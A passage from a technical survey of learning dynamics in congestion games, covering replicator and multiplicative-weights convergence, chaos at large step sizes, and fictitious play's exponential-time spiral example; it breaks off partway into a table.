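The inner sum is the variance of player $i$'s cost across its choices. At the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this variance is 0.0024 for each driver, so $\Psi$ falls at a rate of 0.0048. $\Psi$ stops falling only at points where, for each player, all the choices in use have equal expected costs. These points are the fixed points of the equation, and as in the traffic model, they need not be Nash equilibria. For example, the state with both drivers on A is a fixed point because neither driver puts any probability on B.

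In the two-driver game, the driver who starts with the higher probability of taking A ends up on A, and the other ends up on B. Play converges to the mixed equilibrium only if the two probabilities start equal. Near the mixed equilibrium, the difference between them grows in proportion to $e^{t/4}$. Drivers who start at 0.5005 and 0.4995 and use steps of 0.01 therefore need about 3,000 rounds before each takes its own road with probability 0.95. A starting difference ten times smaller adds only about 920 rounds. Larger games can take longer, and in some potential games related rules take exponentially long.

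Learning rules with the same limit are guaranteed to behave similarly only when their steps are small. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare the exponential rule with a biological model of selection and a model in which players imitate one another. All three have the replicator equation as their limit, yet they can behave very differently in simple congestion games with two choices per player.

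### The Kleinberg–Piliouras–Tardos theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the falling potential to prove that play reaches a pure equilibrium. Because the potential falls, every limit point of a trajectory is a fixed point. The rest of the proof rules out fixed points that are not pure equilibria.

Some fixed points are not Nash equilibria, because a player has an unused choice with a lower cost than the ones in use. These points are unstable. If the player gives the lower-cost choice even a tiny probability, that probability grows at a rate close to the difference in cost, $\hat c_i-c_{i\gamma}$. One example is the point where both drivers use A.

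Mixed Nash equilibria need a subtler argument, for which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the weakly stable equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player is fixed on any single choice it uses, every other randomising player is still indifferent among the choices it uses. Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, since nobody randomises. The mixed equilibrium of the two drivers is not weakly stable, because once driver 2 is fixed on A, driver 1's cost is 1 on A and ½ on B.

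The shape of the potential explains why failing this test makes an equilibrium unstable. Suppose every player shifts its probabilities slightly among the choices it already uses. Each player is indifferent among those choices, so $\Psi$ has no first-order change. Because $\Psi$ is linear in each player's own probabilities, the second-order change contains only products of two different players' shifts, as in the two-driver formula, where the change is proportional to $ab$. If we consider every way of reversing some players' shifts, each product changes sign in half of them, so the second-order changes average to zero. If any is positive, another is negative, so the equilibrium is a saddle, and the replicator equation carries play away in the directions where the potential falls.

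The only exception is when every product term is zero. The term for players $i$ and $j$ is zero exactly when player $j$'s choice does not affect the cost differences among player $i$'s choices. At an equilibrium those differences are zero on average, so they must then be zero for each of player $j$'s choices, which is the definition of weak stability.

A saddle still attracts some starting points, and in a game with infinitely many saddles these points could together have positive volume. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions*, prove that their total volume is zero when costs are linear in load. The starting points from which play stays close to an unstable point forever form a set of zero volume. Any trajectory that converges to the unstable point must eventually enter that set, and running the equation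 backwards from that set for any length of time gives another set of zero volume. They cover all the unstable points with neighbourhoods chosen so that the combined set still has zero volume.

They also close a gap in the first step. A falling potential brings play close to a set of fixed points, but if that set is a continuum, play could drift along it forever. For linear costs, they rule this out with a second function. It measures the distance from one limit point using relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and adds a penalty for choices that cost more than average at that point. This function falls whenever play is near the limit point, so once play comes close enough, it stays close and converges to that point. So from all but a negligible set of starting points, play converges to a single weakly stable equilibrium. The same holds for other costs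 when trajectories converge to single points, as they do when there are finitely many fixed points.

### Why weakly stable equilibria are usually pure

A mixed equilibrium is weakly stable only if certain costs are exactly equal. Suppose exactly two drivers randomise between roads A and B, which cost $c_A(k)$ and $c_B(k)$ when $k$ of the two use them. Driver 1 must be indifferent whichever road driver 2 is fixed on. This requires $c_A(2)=c_B(1)$ when driver 2 is on A and $c_A(1)=c_B(2)$ when driver 2 is on B. The two equalities cannot both hold if costs rise strictly with load.

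When $k\ge2$ players each mix between two choices, weak stability requires $k$ indifference conditions to hold and $k(k-1)/2$ products to equal zero, but only the players' $k$ probabilities can be adjusted to satisfy these equations. This count does not prove that no solution exists, since some equations could follow from others. Kleinberg and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that if the costs of each resource are drawn independently at random from any of a broad class of distributions, then with probability 1 every weakly stable equilibrium is pure.

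Examples often use identical roads, however, whose costs are not randomly drawn. Let three drivers share two roads whose costs equal their loads. Driver 1 always takes A, driver 2 always takes B, and driver 3 takes A with any probability $q$. Driver 3's cost is 2 on either road. Driver 1's expected cost is $1+q$ on A and would be $3-q$ on B, which is no lower, and driver 2 likewise has no reason to switch. Every value of $q$ therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, which is weakly stable because only one player randomises. If drivers 1 and 2 start close to these choices, they soon become almost certain of them. Driver 3's two costs then become equal so fast that its probability settles strictly between 0 and 1. Play therefore converges to a mixed equilibrium from a whole region of starting points. This is harmless here because the loads are 2 and 1 whichever road driver 3 takes, and any small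 difference between $c_A(2)$ and $c_B(2)$ would send driver 3 to the road with the lower cost.

Stability also improves the efficiency guarantee. Panageas and Piliouras weight each equilibrium by the volume of starting points that lead to it, then compare the resulting average cost, measured mainly by the makespan, with the optimum. With $n$ equal jobs and $n$ machines, this ratio is exactly 1, while the ratio for the worst mixed equilibrium grows as $\log n/\log\log n$. In the earlier example of 100 jobs and 100 links, almost every start leads to one job per link. More generally, for equal jobs on machines with linear costs, the weighted ratio is between 1 and 1.5.

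The pure equilibrium that the agents reach depends on where they start. In the two-driver example, half of the possible starting points lead to each equilibrium, but the split is not always even. In a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do well by cooperating but each has a safer option alone, Panageas and Piliouras calculate that about 73.6% of starting points lead to one pure equilibrium and about 26.4% to the other.

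### Rounds instead of continuous time

In the continuous-time theorem, players see expected costs and adjust continuously. In the version for repeated rounds, they draw actual choices and update with a small step. For this update, *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* assumes that players know the cost functions, so after each round they can work out what each of their options would have cost given the others' actual choices. According to Palaiopanos and colleagues' summary of the result, this randomised exponential rule converges to a pure equilibrium with high probability if the step size is small enough. Players may use different step sizes, provided all are sufficiently small, so one can favour fast adjustment and another low long-run regret.

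Random draws matter most when players start with identical probabilities. Suppose both drivers in the game with halved costs take A with probability one half, and use the exponential rule with $\varepsilon=0.1$. If they saw expected costs, these probabilities would never change. But if the first draw puts driver 1 on A and driver 2 on B, driver 1's cost is ½ and would have been 1 on B, so its probability of A rises to 0.513, while driver 2's falls to 0.487. The drivers are now off the line that leads to the saddle, and on average their later updates push them further from it. If both had drawn the same option, their probabilities would have moved in the same direction, but each round at one half has an even chance of separating them.

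Small steps make the average movement follow the replicator equation and keep a few unlucky draws from overwhelming it. They also slow everything down.

### The linear rule with a constant step size

Palaiopanos and colleagues aimed to remove both the randomness and the need for small steps. They state that in any congestion game, the linear rule lowers the expected potential in every round except at a fixed point. The claim covers any admissible constant step sizes, which may differ between players.

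Their tool is an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967. Take a polynomial $P$ with non-negative coefficients, whose variables $x_{ij}$ form several groups of probabilities, each summing to 1. Replace every variable by

$$x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial P/\partial x_{ij}}{\sum_{j'}x_{ij'}\,\partial P/\partial x_{ij'}}$$

$P$ then strictly increases unless the variables did not change. The inequality does not require the changes to be small, so it suits a fixed step size.

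For the two drivers with halved costs the polynomial is short. Write $x_A,x_B$ for driver 1's probabilities and $y_A,y_B$ for driver 2's, and let

$$Q=\Bigl(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Bigr)(x_A+x_B+y_A+y_B)+\tfrac12(x_Ay_B+x_By_A)$$

Its coefficients are non-negative whenever $\varepsilon\le1$. Its derivative with respect to $x_A$ is $\frac1\varepsilon-1+\frac12y_B$, which equals $\frac1\varepsilon$ minus driver 1's expected cost on A. Putting such derivatives into the Baum–Eagon formula gives

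$$x_A\,\frac{1/\varepsilon-c_{1A}}{1/\varepsilon-\hat c_1}=x_A\,\frac{1-\varepsilon c_{1A}}{1-\varepsilon\hat c_1}$$

which is the linear rule. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $Q$ is a constant plus half the chance that the drivers separate, or equivalently a constant minus $\Psi$. So $\Psi$ falls in every round, however close $\varepsilon$ is to 1.

The same construction works in every congestion game if the steps are small enough, but the claim that it works for all admissible steps is too strong. Suppose four drivers choose between two roads, A and B, and each driver's cost is 0.01 if alone on a road and 1 if sharing it. The highest cost is 1, so $\varepsilon=0.99$ is admissible. If all four start with probability 0.6 on A, each driver's expected cost is 0.937 on A and 0.786 on B. One linear step changes the probability of choosing A to 0.33, which is further from one half than before,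 and the expected potential rises from 2.17 to 2.23. After a few more rounds, the probability swings between about 0.12 and 0.89.

The published proof has an error in its check of the coefficients. The inequality needs the coefficients and the derivatives to come from the same polynomial, but the proof takes the coefficients from a rewritten form of the expected costs, which agrees with the original only when the probabilities sum to 1. Adding constants that cancel the negative coefficients repairs the proof, but $\varepsilon_i$ must then satisfy a limit that depends on the game and can be stricter than admissibility. The limit is no stricter than admissibility when each player picks one of several identical resources and costs are linear in load, as in the two-driver game.

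Within the repaired range, a constant step is enough for play to approach the set of fixed points. To show that play reaches a Nash equilibrium, Palaiopanos and colleagues also assume that fixed points are isolated, so that play cannot drift along a continuum like the one with three drivers, and that every player starts with a positive probability on every choice. If the limit were not a Nash equilibrium, some player would have an unused choice that cost less than the player's average. Near the limit, the linear rule would raise that choice's probability in every round, so the probability could not shrink to zero as the limit requires.

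That equilibrium may be mixed. For two drivers who use the same step size, it is mixed exactly when they start with equal probabilities. If one driver is more likely to take A, that driver has a lower expected cost on A than the other does, because the other is less likely to be there. The gap between their odds therefore widens in every round, and they end up on separate roads. Palaiopanos and colleagues give an example with two roads whose costs are 0.25 and 0.35 times the load. Drivers who start with equal probabilities end up taking the first road with probability ¾, at an expected cost of 0.4375 each. In a pure equilibrium, one driver's cost would be 0.25 and the other's 0.35.

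Equal starts are a negligible share of all possible starts, but they are quite likely in practice, for example if every driver runs the same software with the same default settings. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* describes a related result of Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos on load balancing. Players who share one distribution and update it by multiplicative weights reach a symmetric equilibrium of the nonatomic version of the game, so each player keeps randomising. The outlook is better for unequal starts because, as Panageas and Piliouras note, the stability analysis of the replicator equation carries over to deterministic rules in discrete time.

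With a constant step size, a player's average regret vanishes if everyone uses the linear rule and play converges to a Nash equilibrium. But Palaiopanos and colleagues point out that a player must shrink its step size over time to guarantee this against arbitrary opponents.

### Mirror descent

Multiplicative weights belongs to a larger family, mirror descent, in which a player trades off low cost against staying near its current strategy:

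$$p_i(t+1)=\arg\min_{p}\Bigl\{\eta_i\sum_\gamma p_\gamma c_{i\gamma}(t)+D\bigl(p,p_i(t)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the step size and $D$ measures the distance between strategies. If $D$ is relative entropy, the solution multiplies each probability by $e^{-\eta_ic_{i\gamma}}$ and rescales, which is the exponential rule with $1-\varepsilon_i=e^{-\eta_i}$. If $D$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the solution is a gradient descent step projected back onto the set of probability distributions.

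*Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* proves that, under a broad class of rules in this family, the strategies in use converge quickly to an approximate equilibrium in nonatomic games whose cost functions have bounded slopes. Players need to know the posted costs of all routes, but not the cost functions. They may also use different step sizes, a case that Krichene and colleagues left open for their own class of rules. This complicates the proof because the population as a whole no longer moves directly against the slope of the potential. But the potential is convex, and the proof shows that play still descends to its minimum.

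For atomic games, the expected potential is generally not convex, as the saddle point in the two-driver example shows, so this argument cannot establish convergence to a pure equilibrium. The same work extends the method to atomic players who see only their own costs. Each player holds its strategy fixed for many rounds while it estimates the cost of each choice. The players' strategies converge quickly to an approximate mixed equilibrium. The approximation error is small in many natural cases but large in general.

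## Multiplicative weights: when it cycles or turns chaotic

Multiplicative weights reliably reaches a pure equilibrium only if its steps are small. With large steps, players who update simultaneously can overshoot together. Whether they then cycle, behave erratically or still settle depends on the step size, whether the roads are identical and how the players started.

The extreme case is simultaneous best response, in which each driver moves to whichever road would have had the lower cost in the last round. Under this rule, the two drivers from the first example switch roads together forever, but only if they start on the same road. If each driver on a crowded road tossed a coin to decide whether to move, exactly one would move with probability 1/2 in each round, so they would separate after two rounds on average.

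Multiplicative weights shifts probability between actions instead of switching outright, and its weights reflect past costs. Neither feature prevents cycling if the step size is large enough.

### Two identical roads

Suppose that each road costs half its load and that both drivers start with the same probability $x$ of taking A. Write the step size of the exponential rule as $1-\varepsilon=e^{-\eta}$. Road A's expected cost exceeds road B's by $x-\tfrac12$, so each round subtracts $\eta(x-\tfrac12)$ from the log-odds of taking A:

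$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-\eta\,(x_t-\tfrac12)$$

When $x$ is near one half, the log-odds are about $4(x-\tfrac12)$, so each round multiplies the deviation from one half by about $1-\eta/4$. If $\eta$ is below 4, the deviation shrinks and keeps its sign. If $\eta$ is between 4 and 8, the deviation still shrinks but changes sign every round, and if $\eta$ is above 8, it grows.

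In *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018) prove that this local calculation determines long-run play when all drivers start with the same probability. When $\eta\le8$, that probability converges to one half from every starting value strictly between 0 and 1. When $\eta>8$, it converges to an alternation between two values that add up to 1, except from a countable set of starting values that lead exactly to one half.

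Palaiopanos and colleagues had already proved this for $\eta=10$. In a cycle of length two, each round must flip the sign of the log-odds, so $2\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=10(x-\tfrac12)$. The solutions other than one half are about 0.145 and 0.855, and the cycle alternates between them. If both drivers start at 0.6, they are close to the cycle after seven rounds.

On this cycle the drivers collide in about 75% of rounds, and each has an average cost of 0.876. The average cost would be 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium and 0.5 in a pure equilibrium. Each driver takes A half the time on average, so a driver who always used the same road would also have had an average cost of 0.75, and regret grows by about 0.126 per round. At $\eta=20$ the two values are about 0.007 and 0.993, so the drivers switch roads almost as the best-response drivers do.

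Play on identical roads never gets more complicated than this, however large the step, because swapping the names of the roads leaves the game unchanged. Define a combined map that plays one round and then swaps the names. Applying it twice is the same as playing two ordinary rounds. Chotibut and colleagues show that this map has no cycle of length two inside the interval. By a theorem of Oleksandr Sharkovsky, a continuous map of an interval that has a longer cycle must also have one of length two, so the combined map must settle. Ordinary play, without the swap, therefore either settles or alternates between two states.

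A value of 8 for $\eta$ means $\varepsilon\approx0.9997$, which is very large for costs between ½ and 1. But only the product of the step and the cost scale matters, so if the cost of a road were ten times its load, the threshold would be $\eta=0.4$, or $\varepsilon\approx0.33$.

### Different roads and a cycle of three

Let the roads cost $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times their load. With a common start, the update has the same form as before:

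$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-\kappa\,(x_t-b),\qquad \kappa=(\alpha+\beta)\,\eta,\quad b=\frac{2\beta-\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the probability of taking the first road at the mixed equilibrium, and $\kappa$ is the effective step. One round multiplies a small deviation from $b$ by $1-\kappa b(1-b)$, so the equilibrium becomes unstable on this line when $\kappa$ exceeds $2/(b(1-b))$.

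Palaiopanos and colleagues' second example again uses the roads with costs of 0.25 and 0.35 times the load, but with the exponential rule and $\varepsilon=1-e^{-40}$. This gives $b=\tfrac34$ and $\kappa=24$, well above the threshold of about 10.7. After three rounds, a common probability of 0.4 falls to about 0.242, while one of 0.5 rises to about 0.996. The map is continuous, so some starting value between 0.4 and 0.5 returns exactly to itself after three rounds. That value is about 0.42, and the cycle runs through 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83.

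Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length. Such a map also has an uncountable "scrambled" set of starting points, a property called Li–Yorke chaos. Any two trajectories from this set repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart by more than some fixed distance.

Chotibut and colleagues extend the example to all games with two drivers and two such roads, provided that the costs differ and neither coefficient is more than twice the other. They prove that a cycle of three exists once the step is large enough. Because the updates to the log-odds add up, the probability after three rounds is below its starting value exactly when the three probabilities used in those rounds sum to more than $3b$. Suppose $b<\tfrac12$ and the starting probability $x$ is between $3b-1$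 and $b$. Because $x$ is below $b$, the next probability is higher, and with a large enough step it is close to 1. The sum then exceeds $3b$, so the third update takes the probability below $x$. A rise after one round and a fall below the start after three together imply a cycle of three. On identical roads, $b=\tfrac12$ and $3b-1=b$, so no such $x$ exists.

The theorem guarantees that irregular trajectories exist but does not show that a typical starting point produces one. The three-step cycle in the example is unstable because a small error in the common probability grows about elevenfold each time through the cycle.

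### Drivers who start apart

In all of these examples, the two drivers start with exactly the same probability. Palaiopanos and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on this, and they leave open whether learning can also fail to converge from other starting points.

Let the drivers take A with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Driver 1's log-odds fall by $\kappa(y-b)$ and driver 2's by $\kappa(x-b)$, so the difference $D$ between their log-odds changes by

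$$D_{t+1}=D_t+\kappa\,(x_t-y_t)$$

If driver 1 is more likely to take A, both terms on the right are positive, and the difference grows in every round. When the difference is small, $x-y\approx x(1-x)D$, so each round multiplies the difference by $1+\kappa x(1-x)$. On the cycle at $\kappa=10$ this factor is about 2.24, so a difference of one in a million reaches order one after about 17 rounds.

A run at $\kappa=10$ on identical roads shows how little it takes:

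| Round | Both start at 0.60 | Driver 1, from 0.60 | Driver 2, from 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.379 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.412 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.810 | 0.963 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The drivers in the last two columns overshoot together for three rounds and then separate.

The same 2018 work by Chotibut and colleagues proves that this always happens. For every step size and every $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, any unequal start leads to a pure equilibrium in which the driver who was initially more likely to take A takes A. Once the two probabilities are on opposite sides of $b$, each driver expects a lower cost on the road it already favours, and the probabilities move steadily to 1 and 0. They must reach opposite sides, because otherwise both would stay away from 0 and 1, which would keep $D$ bounded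 even though $D$ would grow by at least a fixed amount each round.

So the two-driver examples need exact symmetry, which would soon break if the drivers updated based on their actual random choices. The theorem covers two drivers with a common step size and linear costs, so it does not rule out persistent cycles from unequal starts in larger games.

The objection is also weaker when there are more drivers. If $N$ drivers choose between two roads with linear costs and all start from the same point, they follow the same equation with an effective step of $\kappa=(N-1)(\alpha+\beta)\eta$. A small difference between any two drivers then grows by a factor of only $1+\kappa x(1-x)/(N-1)$ per round, because each driver contributes only a small part of the total load. With 1,001 drivers on the cycle at $\kappa=10$, a difference takes about 560 rounds to double, and a difference of one in a million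 takes about 11,000 rounds to reach order one. So although the cycle may be temporary, it can last longer than any period that matters to the drivers.

### Large populations

In a nonatomic game, every driver faces the same costs, so drivers with the same step size add the same amount to their log-odds, and the differences between their log-odds stay fixed.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analyse this case with a total demand of $N$ and two routes. If a share $x$ takes the first route, the costs are $\alpha Nx$ and $\beta N(1-x)$, with $\alpha+\beta=1$. Everyone starts with the same probability and uses the exponential rule. The share follows the equation above with $\kappa=N\eta$ and $b=\beta$, where $b$ is now the share on the first route at the unique equilibrium. The equilibrium becomes unstable when demand exceeds

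$$N^*=\frac{2}{b(1-b)\,\eta}$$

They call this the network's carrying capacity. For identical routes with $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is about 796. When demand exceeds the capacity, traffic on identical routes alternates between two patterns. When the routes differ, further growth in demand eventually produces Li–Yorke chaos. Their plots for $b=0.7$ show the usual sequence as demand rises: a steady share, a cycle of two, a cycle of four and then irregular movement.

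Assuming that all drivers start with the same habits simplifies the analysis but does not cause the instability. If their starting habits differ, the system becomes unstable when $\kappa$ times the average of $x_i(1-x_i)$ exceeds 2, where $x_i$ is driver $i$'s probability at the equilibrium. This average is largest when all drivers are alike, so diversity raises the value of $\kappa$ at which instability begins. For example, if half the drivers take the first of two identical routes with probability 0.9 and the rest take it with probability 0.1, the threshold rises from 8 to about 22. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that chaos can still arise in a large and diverse population, with losses for every individual.

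The long-run average share on each route equals its equilibrium share, even when play is chaotic. After $T$ rounds, the log-odds have changed by $-\kappa$ times the sum of the deviations $x_t-b$. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share stays away from 0 and 1, so the log-odds stay bounded. The sum is then bounded too, and the average deviation shrinks as $1/T$. The two routes therefore have the same long-run average cost.

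But most drivers are on a route on the days when it is crowded, so they pay more than these averages suggest. Chotibut and colleagues derive the extra cost from the variance of the share around $b$:

$$\frac{\text{average total cost}}{\text{optimal total cost}}=1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)},\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{T}=N\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

On identical routes the ratio is about 1.50 at $\kappa=10$ and 1.97 at $\kappa=20$, and it approaches 2, its worst possible value, as demand grows. The ratio starts to rise as soon as demand passes the threshold, and exceeding the threshold by 1% adds about 3% to the average cost. Every equilibrium of this game is optimal, so its price of anarchy is 1. The guarantee for no-regret play does not apply, because a fixed step of this size makes regret grow in proportion to time.

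The relevance of this result to real traffic depends on how drivers weigh delays. The effective step grows with demand because a fixed $\eta$ multiplies costs in absolute units, such as minutes, and delays lengthen as traffic grows. If drivers instead responded to costs as a share of the worst possible delay, more demand would not change $\kappa$. Chotibut and colleagues object that such rescaling hides slow learning, since a regret that looks small as a share of the worst delay may still be large in minutes. This is a fair criticism of regret bounds, but it does not establish how strongly people respond to an extra minute.

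*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites laboratory experiments in which the estimated strength of people's response to costs is sometimes in double digits. Those estimates depend on the units of the payoffs, so they alone do not show that commuters exceed the threshold.

### Other rules and shorter memories

Other learning rules share this instability. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, study the wider family of rules that favour the choice with the best total record, subject to a penalty on extreme strategies. They require the penalty to be steep enough near 0 and 1 to keep every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Each rule replaces the log-odds in the update with another increasing function of $x$, and the threshold for $\kappa$ is twice that function's slope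 at $b$. For multiplicative weights the slope is $1/(b(1-b))$, which gives the threshold above. All these rules become chaotic on two non-identical routes when demand is high enough, but their average shares still converge to the equilibrium.

For multiplicative weights, a stable equilibrium attracts every starting share strictly between 0 and 1, but this is not true of the whole family. Bielawski and colleagues construct a penalty for which the equilibrium at $b=0.61$ is stable up to $\kappa\approx3.28$, yet the system is already chaotic at $\kappa=3.25$. Shares that start near the equilibrium return to it, but others may never do so, so checking that small disturbances die out is not enough to show that learning converges.

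Forgetting old costs has a mixed effect. In their 2022 work, Bielawski and colleagues multiply the old log-odds by $1-\sigma$ before each update, so that $\sigma=0$ is multiplicative weights and $\sigma=1$ keeps only the last round. For large steps, almost every start leads to a cycle of two if

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{2-\sigma}<b<\frac{1}{2-\sigma}$$

Outside this range, play is chaotic. With $\sigma=0.5$, the range runs from one third to two thirds, so play in a game with $b=0.4$ alternates predictably, whereas it would be chaotic under full memory.

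Forgetting replaces chaos with a cycle, but it also makes the equilibrium unstable at a lower $\kappa$. At $b=0.4$, a discount of $\sigma=0.5$ lowers the threshold for $\kappa$ from about 8.3 to about 6.1. Even below the threshold, play settles away from the Nash equilibrium, because the discount keeps pulling probabilities towards one half. At $\kappa=5$, the share settles at about 0.43 instead of 0.40.

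### What a chaotic system usually does

A system can have Li–Yorke chaos and still behave in a quite orderly way from almost every start. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study multiplicative weights on two routes. If the equilibrium share is a fraction $k/n$ in lowest terms and the step is large enough, almost all starting shares lead to a single cycle of length $n$. For example, with $b=\tfrac34$ and $\kappa=40$, the share on the first route follows a stable cycle of four rounds: about 0.008, then above 0.999 twice, then 0.992. Nearly everyone takes the first route in three rounds out of four, which keeps its average share at $\tfrac34$, and the average cost is about 1.98 times the optimum. The scrambled set still exists, but a simulation would almost never start in it.

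Behavior is more varied at moderate step sizes. Near $\kappa=31.05$ and $b=0.375$, Bielawski and colleagues find numerical evidence that typical starting points lead to persistent irregular movement. At $\kappa=26$ and $b=0.3868$, they find two stable cycles, one of four rounds and one of six, and the starting share determines which one the population reaches. Where typical trajectories share the same long-run distribution of traffic, average cost and regret are predictable even if each day's traffic is not.

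### Remedies and their costs

A smaller step is the direct remedy. In the two-route model, a designer who knows the largest possible cost $M$ can set $\eta=1/M$. Since $M$ is at least $N/2$, the effective step is then at most 2, which is below the threshold of at least 8. With this choice, the deviation from equilibrium roughly halves each round on identical routes, but a small deviation takes about 69 rounds to halve when $b=0.99$. The designer also needs to know the demand, because a safe step may become unsafe if demand later grows tenfold.

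Steps that shrink over time eventually fall below the threshold, so it need not be known in advance, but this can take many rounds. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt t$ and identical routes, the equilibrium remains unstable until about round $(N/8)^2$, which is a million rounds for a demand of 8,000. Steps of $1/t$ would pass the threshold after about 1,000 rounds, but agents would adapt much more slowly afterwards. Chotibut and colleagues (2019) note that if demand keeps growing in proportion to $\sqrt t$, steps of $1/\sqrt t$ may never become small enough to end the chaos.

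The linear rule does not cycle or become chaotic in either of Palaiopanos and colleagues' examples at the same $\varepsilon$, because it lowers the expected potential there. In the game with identical roads and $\varepsilon=1-e^{-10}$, drivers who both start at 0.6 move almost exactly to one half in one round. This ends the cycle but leaves them at the mixed equilibrium. The rule also needs an upper bound on costs, and even then it can oscillate, as it does with the four drivers in the previous section.

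Taking turns works at any step size, because the exponential rule never raises the updating driver's expected cost, and so the expected potential cannot rise. If both drivers start at 0.6 with $\eta=10$, driver 1 moves to 0.36, driver 2 responds by moving to 0.86, and driver 1 then moves to 0.01, so they have separated after three updates. But someone must organise the turns, and one pass through $N$ drivers takes $N$ updates. In a large population, a random tenth of the drivers could update each day instead. Near the equilibrium, this affects total traffic in the same way as a step one tenth as large, so it raises the threshold tenfold and slows a cautious population's approach to equilibrium by about the same factor.

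## Fictitious play and follow the regularized leader

Small steps prevent the oscillations described above, but they do not guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium in a reasonable time. Multiplicative weights with a constant step ranks a player's choices by their total cost since the first round. If another choice starts to have a lower cost per round, the player does not favor it until its total cost is also the lowest. In some potential games these delays compound, and two players with six choices each can take millions of rounds to reach an equilibrium.

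### Two rules that use the whole record

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949. Each player treats the frequencies of its opponent's past choices as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. With two players, this means picking the choice that would have had the lowest total cost so far:

$$k_i^{t+1}\in\arg\min_k\sum_{\tau\le t}c_i(k,s_{-i}^{\tau})$$

Theorists also call this rule "follow the leader", and the formula extends it to any number of players.

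Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the players' average strategies under fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every potential game, whatever the first choices and however players break ties. The choices themselves may not converge, as the example of two drivers and two roads with delay equal to load shows. Suppose that A's total delay starts 0.5 above B's in driver 1's record and 0.6 above B's in driver 2's. Both drivers choose B, which adds 1 more to B's total than to A's, so both choose A in the next round. They continue to switch together and collide in every round, while their average strategies approach the mixed equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights, any difference between the drivers' starting probabilities would eventually separate them, but here the small difference between their records has no effect. As in the first example, where the drivers also keep switching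 together, regret grows in proportion to time, so fictitious play is not a no-regret rule.

Follow the regularized leader (FTRL) adds a penalty $R$ on extreme strategies:

$$p_i^{t+1}=\arg\min_p\Bigl\{\sum_{\tau\le t}\sum_k p_k\,c_{ik}^{\tau}+\frac{1}{\eta_t}R(p)\Bigr\}$$

Here $c_{ik}^\tau$ is the cost of choice $k$ in round $\tau$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. Suppose the total cost so far is 10 on road A and 11 on road B, and $\eta=\tfrac12$. Fictitious play chooses A with certainty. If $R$ is negative entropy, $\sum_kp_k\ln p_k$, FTRL is the exponential version of multiplicative weights and chooses A with probability 0.62. If $R$ is half the sum of squared probabilities, FTRL chooses A with probability 0.75, and would choose it with certainty if A's total were lower by 2. As $\eta$ grows, the penalty matters less and FTRL approaches fictitious play. With step sizes of $t^{-\alpha}$ for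 any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, FTRL is a no-regret rule.

### The spiral game

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) built a family of games in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* to measure how long fictitious play can take. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the same payoff, which they want to be high. The table below gives the payoffs when each player has six choices, with empty cells meaning zero.

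| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| Row 2 | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| Row 3 | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| Row 4 | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| Row 5 | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | | | | | |

The numbers from 1 to 11 spiral inwards from the bottom left corner. Each positive entry below 11 has exactly one larger entry in its row or column, and that entry is the next number. The only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is at 11.

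This is also a congestion game in which delays never fall as load rises. Six streets cross six avenues. Player 1 drives along a street and player 2 along an avenue, so their routes share exactly one crossing. That crossing delays each of them by 11 minus the entry in the table, and a crossing with only one driver causes no delay.

Suppose play starts at the entry 1, in row 6 and column 1. Against column 1, row 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and row 6 gives 1, so player 1 switches to row 1 in round 2. Player 2 switches to column 6 in round 4, and both players now receive 3. Player 1 would receive 4 in row 5, but over the first three rounds row 1 would have earned 6 and row 5 nothing. Row 5 catches up by only 1 per round, so player 1 switches to it after seven rounds. By then column 6 has a total of 27 for player 2, while column 2, the next one on the spiral, has zero. Player 2 needs 27 rounds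 to switch to column 2.

Let $T_k$ be the number of rounds that play spends at entry $k$. When play arrives there, the choice that must change has a record of $k-1$ for every round of the previous two stages, because the opponent made the same choice throughout them. Its replacement has a record of zero and gains 1 per round. Apart from an extra round that a tie can cause,

$$T_k=(k-1)(T_{k-1}+T_{k-2})$$

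The factorials satisfy this equation, so $T_k$ grows in proportion to $k!$. The table shows the full run when players break ties in favour of the lower-numbered row or column.

| Payoff | Row, column | First round | Rounds spent there |
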